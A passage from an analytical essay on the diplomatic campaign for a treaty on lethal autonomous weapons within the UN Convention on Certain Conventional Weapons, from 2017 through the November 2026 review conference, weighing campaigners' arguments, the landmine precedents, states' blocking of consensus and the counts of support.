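Human Rights Watch had already called such measures "clearly inadequate" on 15 November 2017. The speaker may well have been Goose. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2017 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2017) has the entry "Human Rights Watch (Mr.)", which suggests the speaker was not Wareham or Docherty. But the log in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts of the High Contracting Parties to the CCW* (2017) gives only the organisation's name, so the speaker's identity is unconfirmed.

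Goose granted that declarations, codes, best practices and better weapons reviews might have "useful aspects". According to Human Rights Watch, however, they all seemed to assume that states would pursue autonomous weapons, and they would slow progress towards a ban.

The complaint that a declaration would presuppose the weapons was too sweeping. A declaration that human control is necessary would not have endorsed weapons without it. The organisation's own later proposal also presupposes that some autonomous systems will exist, since it includes positive obligations for permitted systems.

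It is harder to judge whether voluntary measures slowed a treaty. The group spent much of 2018 and 2019 on principles, but the governments most opposed to a treaty also opposed the Franco-German declaration, so dropping it would hardly have produced a ban sooner. Non-binding texts can still give treaty opponents something to cite. The United States' *Possible options for addressing the humanitarian and international security challenges* (2020) cited the principle on compliance with the law as recognition of the technology's benefits.

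The campaigners' later criticism was more measured. In November 2019 Wareham told CCW members that the challenges "will only increase until there is regulation". In a later survey of the talks, Human Rights Watch accepted that declarations, codes and greater transparency "have value", though it still wanted a treaty. In its review of the 2020 debate, Human Rights Watch (2021) cited Algeria's view that the principles were "not an end in themselves" and needed a legal foundation. This is the better objection, because a government that abandons a voluntary code may embarrass itself but breaks no law, and its successor need not feel bound by it.

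### Landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers

Goose had answered the existing-law argument in April 2015, before the formal talks began. He told delegates that when campaigners first sought bans on antipersonnel mines and cluster munitions, military lawyers called each ban unnecessary and unachievable because humanitarian law was sufficient. States later adopted both bans. Goose expected the legal objections to banning autonomous weapons to fade in the same way. He also expected countries to agree on a comprehensive ban "in a matter of a few years", but more than eleven years later there is no such treaty.

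The history shows that general rules on protecting civilians need not rule out a specific ban, although not everyone came to agree. The United States stayed out of the cluster munition treaty and wrote in its 2018 paper that the treaty's prohibitions were not customary law. Campaigners against mines and cluster munitions could point to years of casualties that existing law had failed to prevent, whereas Goose in 2015 was asking governments to act on a forecast.

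Mines and cluster munitions are also physical objects that inspectors can count and armies can destroy, while autonomy is a function that engineers can add to a drone, a missile or a gun, sometimes through software alone. The difference matters more for verification than for definition. The mine treaty already defines mines by what sets them off, and the cluster munition treaty exempts certain weapons with few submunitions, partly on the condition that each submunition can detect and engage a single target. The United States used this exemption to good effect in 2018, since a treaty Goose had helped bring about treats a form of machine targeting as a safeguard for civilians.

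Blinding lasers are the closest precedent for acting early, but the 1995 protocol bans only lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. Armies gave up rather little, since they kept their laser rangefinders and target designators. A ban on weapons outside human control could similarly prohibit one use of a technology and allow others, though it would require militaries to give up something they may value much more than blinding lasers.

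Goose also rejected the suggestion that states could confine autonomous weapons to narrow, lawful missions. He called it "inconceivable" that the weapons would stay in such roles, particularly after governments with little respect for the law acquired them, and thought the history of warfare showed that armies use weapons in every way they can. The example of the Phalanx, a shipboard anti-missile gun, partly supports his view, because the United States adapted it to protect land bases from rockets and mortars. However, it was still shooting at munitions, so its new role was also limited.

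His prediction is also hard to reconcile with the positive obligations he called for in 2019, which would fail too if armies never respect limits on a weapon's role. He would need to argue that binding limits hold better than voluntary ones, which is plausible but a weaker claim than the one he made in 2015.

### Whether the principles led towards law

Wareham (2018), in *Statement on the Way Forward*, thanked the chair for a "substantive outcome" after the group produced its principles, and in September 2020 Docherty credited them with leading to more substantive discussion. Some evidence supports this. Jānis Kārkliņš of Latvia, who chaired the group in 2020, asked governments how they would put the principles into practice, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2020) answered with a commentary on how to make meaningful human control a requirement. Kārkliņš drew six points of agreement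 from the governments' replies. One of them, SIPRI reported, was that the group still had to determine the type and extent of human involvement, which the principles had left open and which became the next subject.

In 2023 CCW members gave the group the mandate that led to the rolling text, according to Digital Watch. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* reports that France and Germany, which had thought a ban premature in 2017, later joined 40 other states in declaring the draft elements ready for negotiation. One would expect this shift if voluntary measures were a step towards law, but it doesn't prove that the principles caused it, since the technology and the wars in which armies used it were also changing.

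Other governments accepted the same principles but did not change their positions. Britain did not join the 42, and it still regarded existing law as the suitable framework in its *Input to UN Secretary-General's Report on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, which answered a General Assembly request of December 2023. Russia (2024) likewise told CCW members that the law "does not need to be adapted".

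## The dispute over consensus and where to negotiate

On 15 November 2017 Human Rights Watch asked the Geneva delegates for at least four weeks of talks in 2018, a negotiating mandate at the end of that year and a finished protocol by the end of 2019. Its speaker said that the CCW had succeeded on an issue only when it spent that much time on it.

Governments allotted ten days to the 2018 talks. Few argued for more, mainly because of worries about money, according to Wareham. Four diplomats with posts in the process tried to move the first session from April to February, but in January the group's chair went back to the April dates after checking room availability and finances.

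The talks had already lost half their time in 2017, when unpaid dues, mostly Brazil's, led to the cancellation of a session. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots called 2017 a "lost year", but the military powers did not cause the cancellation, and Brazil, which came out in support of a ban that November, had no obvious reason to stall.

Four weeks also probably would not have been enough. States later agreed to hold 20 days of talks over 2020 and 2021. The expert group still could not agree on any recommendations for the 2021 review conference, according to Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action*, a 2022 report on other ways to negotiate a treaty.

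### Who blocked the talks from 2018 to 2021

A forum that decides by consensus has no voting record, so most lists of the states that blocked progress come from campaigners. The lists differ from one meeting to the next.

In August 2018 the experts finished before dawn on a Saturday with ten non-binding principles. Wareham told reporters that the "usual suspects", including the United States, Russia, Israel and South Korea, had kept the text from being more binding, and that Australia had unexpectedly joined them, according to the Voice of America report *Group* (2018). She did not mention Britain, which had opposed even a political declaration the year before.

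In March 2019 The Guardian reported that Britain was speaking against legal regulation, along with Australia, Israel, Russia and the United States. In August 2019 Human Rights Watch singled out Russia and the United States for opposing treaty negotiations. The session that month added an eleventh principle but did not open negotiations, and Goose said the talks looked like "an attempt to buy time".

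That was a charge about motive, which is hard to establish. The opposing governments had given reasons, such as the lack of a definition, that at least some of them probably believed. But delay helps a government that is developing the weapons, whatever its reasons. Palestine argued at the 2021 review conference that postponing action gives developers time to keep working before any rules exist.

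The pandemic caused much of the delay in 2020. Goose spoke to reporters in Geneva by video link on 10 August, the day a postponed CCW meeting should have opened. He said technology was "clearly racing forward" while some of the diplomacy was stalling. He was still confident that there would be regulation, and thought the open questions were when it would come and how comprehensive it would be. Human Rights Watch called the United States and Russia the "most problematic" states in the search for consensus, according to AFP's *Human Rights Watch eyes treaty banning 'killer robots'* (2020).

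The group met that September, with some delegates in the room and others online. Russia stayed away and later insisted that the meeting had "no official status". Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic wrote that this dispute contributed to the last-minute postponement of the CCW's annual meeting in November. Members did not agree on a new programme of work until April 2021, and the experts' next meeting, in June, was informal. This is the best-documented obstruction of the period because Russia set out its objection in an official paper.

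The review conference of December 2021 was supposed to decide what came next. Human Rights Watch (2021) held Russia, the United States, India and Israel "primarily responsible" for preventing an agreement to negotiate. Its 2022 report gave Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States as examples of states that had opposed a binding protocol. Both lists could be accurate, since preventing an agreement to negotiate is slightly different from opposing a binding protocol, but someone who read only one would get the wrong impression of either India or the United Kingdom.

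Acheson (2021) described the last days of the conference in *Multilateralism vs. consensus in the quest for a mandate*, written for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, which also campaigns for a treaty. Russia objected even to mentions of cluster munitions and of a summary by the expert group's chair. The American delegation defended the process, saying that disappointment was not failure and that the "essence of multilateralism" was to recognise differences and keep working until everyone could agree. Austria replied, in effect, that getting something rather than nothing was not good enough on such an urgent issue.

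The conference gave the experts ten days in 2022 to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". Goose called the outcome "wholly inadequate" and said countries needed "a different avenue". He also complained that two states had vetoed a proposal for informal consultations on incendiary weapons. Those states were Russia and Cuba, and Human Rights Watch itself listed Cuba as a supporter of new law on autonomous weapons. Cuba's veto suggests that the trouble with the consensus rule goes beyond a few military powers, since even a government that wanted a treaty on one weapon was willing to block talks on another.

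### How large the majority was

Goose and his colleagues said throughout that a small minority was holding back most of the world. Their own counts only partly supported this. They listed 22 states in favour of a ban in November 2017, 28 in August 2019 and 30 in August 2020. The 40 they listed in December 2021 were states that wanted new law "to ban and restrict" the weapons, which is a broader category, so the last increase does not mean that ten more governments had come to support a ban.

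Even 40 states would have been less than a third of the CCW's 125 or so members. China was on the 2020 and 2021 lists, although it supported a ban only on use, which would leave it free to develop and produce the weapons.

The campaigners reached a majority by counting governments that had spoken through groups. In 2017 Venezuela called for new law on behalf of the Non-Aligned Movement, which has more than 100 members, and Wareham concluded that "most states" now saw the need for it. A group statement is some evidence of its members' views, since they can object to the wording, but it doesn't reliably predict what any one of them will do. In 2021 Human Rights Watch named India, a member of the movement, as one of the four main obstacles to negotiations.

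Human Rights Watch found a majority another way, by arguing that calling for human control over the use of force was "effectively equivalent" to backing a ban on weapons that operate without it. This has some logic, because if a person must control every attack, nobody can properly use a weapon that makes such control impossible. But a government can accept the principle and still refuse to put it in a treaty.

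Human Rights Watch recorded that India and Japan both used the phrase "meaningful human control" in September 2020. But India was on the organisation's list of blockers 15 months later, and Japan told the United Nations in May 2024 that it wanted effective rules rather than legally binding provisions, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report. So the equivalence claim can't be used to count support for a treaty. In 2021 most states probably wanted binding rules of some kind, if group statements count, but far fewer had individually asked for a ban.

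By 2026 the campaigners no longer needed the equivalence argument. In August Stop Killer Robots (2026), as the coalition now calls itself, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's draft. Of these, 66 were CCW members, just over half of the 128. Midway through the November review conference, the coalition published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The figure is the coalition's own, and its counts can include states outside the CCW. But even if 30 of the 98 were not members, the other 68 would still be a majority of the CCW's membership.

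More states backed resolutions in the UN General Assembly. In December 2024 it passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with Belarus, North Korea and Russia opposed. On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on CCW members to move to negotiations. The United States and Israel joined the three earlier opponents, and China abstained, 日本時事新聞 reported. However, the committee asked for negotiations on an instrument, and a government could vote for that while hoping the instrument would be non-binding, so the 98 are a better measure of support for a treaty than the 163.

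### Whether to leave the CCW

In August 2020, Human Rights Watch was still willing to accept either a new CCW protocol or a separate treaty. In July 2021, it asked governments to try the review conference first and to go elsewhere if that failed. After December 2021, it stopped recommending the CCW as the place to negotiate, although it still lobbied there. Before the 2026 conference, it warned that a failure to take decisive action would leave civilians "dangerously exposed".

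The precedents were the treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions, which Goose knew well. Their supporters gave up on forums that required consensus, set their own deadlines and negotiated outside the United Nations with governments that shared their aim. Each treaty took less than two years. States could also negotiate through the General Assembly, as they did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. Either route lets governments decide by vote, so no government has a veto.

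The CCW meetings of 2022 gave the organisation new arguments. In March Russia refused to adopt the agenda because its representatives could not travel to Geneva, ostensibly due to sanctions over its invasion of Ukraine. The experts lost two of their five days and spent the other three in informal sessions. In July Russia and India tried to stop non-governmental organisations from commenting on the draft report, according to Human Rights Watch. The United States and other governments defended those groups' right to speak. The two main opponents of a treaty also held different positions on regulation, as the United States favoured voluntary commitments while Russia opposed any new rules.

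In *Statement by Russia*, Vorontsov (2025) told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that Russia had an "unwavering commitment" to the CCW. Russia's behaviour there gives reason to doubt this. Japan's defence of consensus deserves more attention. In 2024 it argued that rules would be effective only if states reached them by agreement and the countries with advanced technology took part. 日本時事新聞 wrote that a treaty without China, North Korea, Russia and the United States would bind Japan and leave its neighbours' weapons unregulated. The same objection applies to any treaty that the main developers refuse to join, because the states it binds are those that need it least.

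This is a serious objection, but keeping the talks in the CCW would not necessarily resolve it. Members can decline any CCW protocol, so if Russia allowed one to be adopted but did not join it, Japan would be just as exposed as under a separate treaty. Consensus does make the military powers more likely to find the text acceptable, because it lets them remove whatever they could not accept.

The claim that a separate treaty would bind only countries with no use for the weapons is also too strong. France and Germany have large arms industries and are among the 42 states that declared the draft elements ready for negotiation. It is less clear whether they would follow the campaigners into talks outside the CCW, particularly if the United States did not take part.

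The campaigners usually answer that a treaty stigmatises a weapon and so influences even states that never join. The 1997 landmine treaty gives this some support. The United States has not joined it, but its forces have barely used antipersonnel mines since the 1991 Gulf War. But Russia, which is also outside the treaty, has laid them widely in Ukraine. Stigma also seems to weaken when governments are frightened. The United States agreed to supply antipersonnel mines to Ukraine in 2024, and in 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland decided to leave the treaty because of the threat from Russia.

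Autonomous weapons would probably be harder to stigmatize than landmines. A doctor can tell that a mine has injured someone, but after a drone strike, neither the victim nor a journalist may be able to find out whether a person or the software chose the target. The nuclear ban treaty is not encouraging either, since no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

The United States appears to take stigma seriously, since in 2018 it urged governments not to "stigmatize" the technology. It has also opposed a protocol it would be free to stay out of, which would make little sense if it expected the protocol to have no effect on outsiders. A separate treaty might well restrain democracies that care what allies and voters think, but it would do much less to restrain Russia, at least during a war. Russia's neighbours therefore have good reason to hesitate about a separate treaty, though that is not a reason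 to expect better from the CCW.

### The review conference of November 2026

The seventh review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 with a Swiss ambassador, Julien Thöni, presiding. In a working paper of 4 November, the United States had argued for a non-binding instrument, which governments could revise as technology changed and apply without waiting for ratification. It added that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate a protocol within a year, and thought states should settle the remaining disagreements during the negotiations instead of holding another round of discussion. 日本時事新聞 compared these proposals with a third one from the conference papers and with the final decision:

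| Proposal or decision | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Seven states | A new protocol | Draft for the 2027 annual meeting | 25 in 2027 |
| Conference paper | A new protocol | Draft for the 2028 annual meeting | 15 a year |
| Decision adopted | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report to the 2028 annual meeting | 10 a year |

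Under the decision, the expert group will "elaborate" an instrument by consensus. It must also recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol. This goes a little further than the group's 2023 mandate, which was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" (CCW, 2025). The United States did not get the longer timetable it wanted or an agreement that the instrument would be non-binding, but the decision does not use the word "negotiate".

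The official text confirms that members could not adopt an agenda, rules of procedure or the opening part of a final declaration. It does not identify the objectors, so the evidence about them comes from reporters and observers. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reported from Geneva that Russia blocked the agenda on the Monday and at the end refused to accept the word "negotiate". According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), the Guardian similarly reported that an all-night session failed to overcome Russian objections and broke down just before five on Saturday morning. The day before, Euronews had also attributed the delay to Russia in the headline of *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026).

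The United States' position is clear, but its tactics in the talks are less so. In September, Reuters' *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that the two countries' opposition cast doubt on the expert group's final session, although that session ended in agreement. In November the United States was among the states that opposed a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban, according to a Swissinfo report that Ziegler (2026) reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributed the weakened agreement to both countries. The Associated Press reported that activists accused both of blocking stronger language but blamed Russia for most of the obstruction (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree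 to more talks*, 2026).

Russia seems to have blocked the negotiating mandate in the final hours, while the United States had argued in writing against the treaty that the mandate was meant to produce. These accounts do not establish whether the United States would have blocked the mandate alone if Russia had given way, but the US working paper and October vote suggest that it might have.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the glass might be half empty. The Swiss foreign ministry called it a significant step forward. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", and the International Committee of the Red Cross said an opportunity had been missed. In 2022 Human Rights Watch had predicted that the CCW would at best produce a voluntary commitment. The new decision has not disproved that prediction, though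 it leaves a binding protocol possible.

The experts will next meet on 1 March 2027. Their recommendation on a protocol is due in 2028, and they must adopt it by consensus, so either Russia or the United States could block it.
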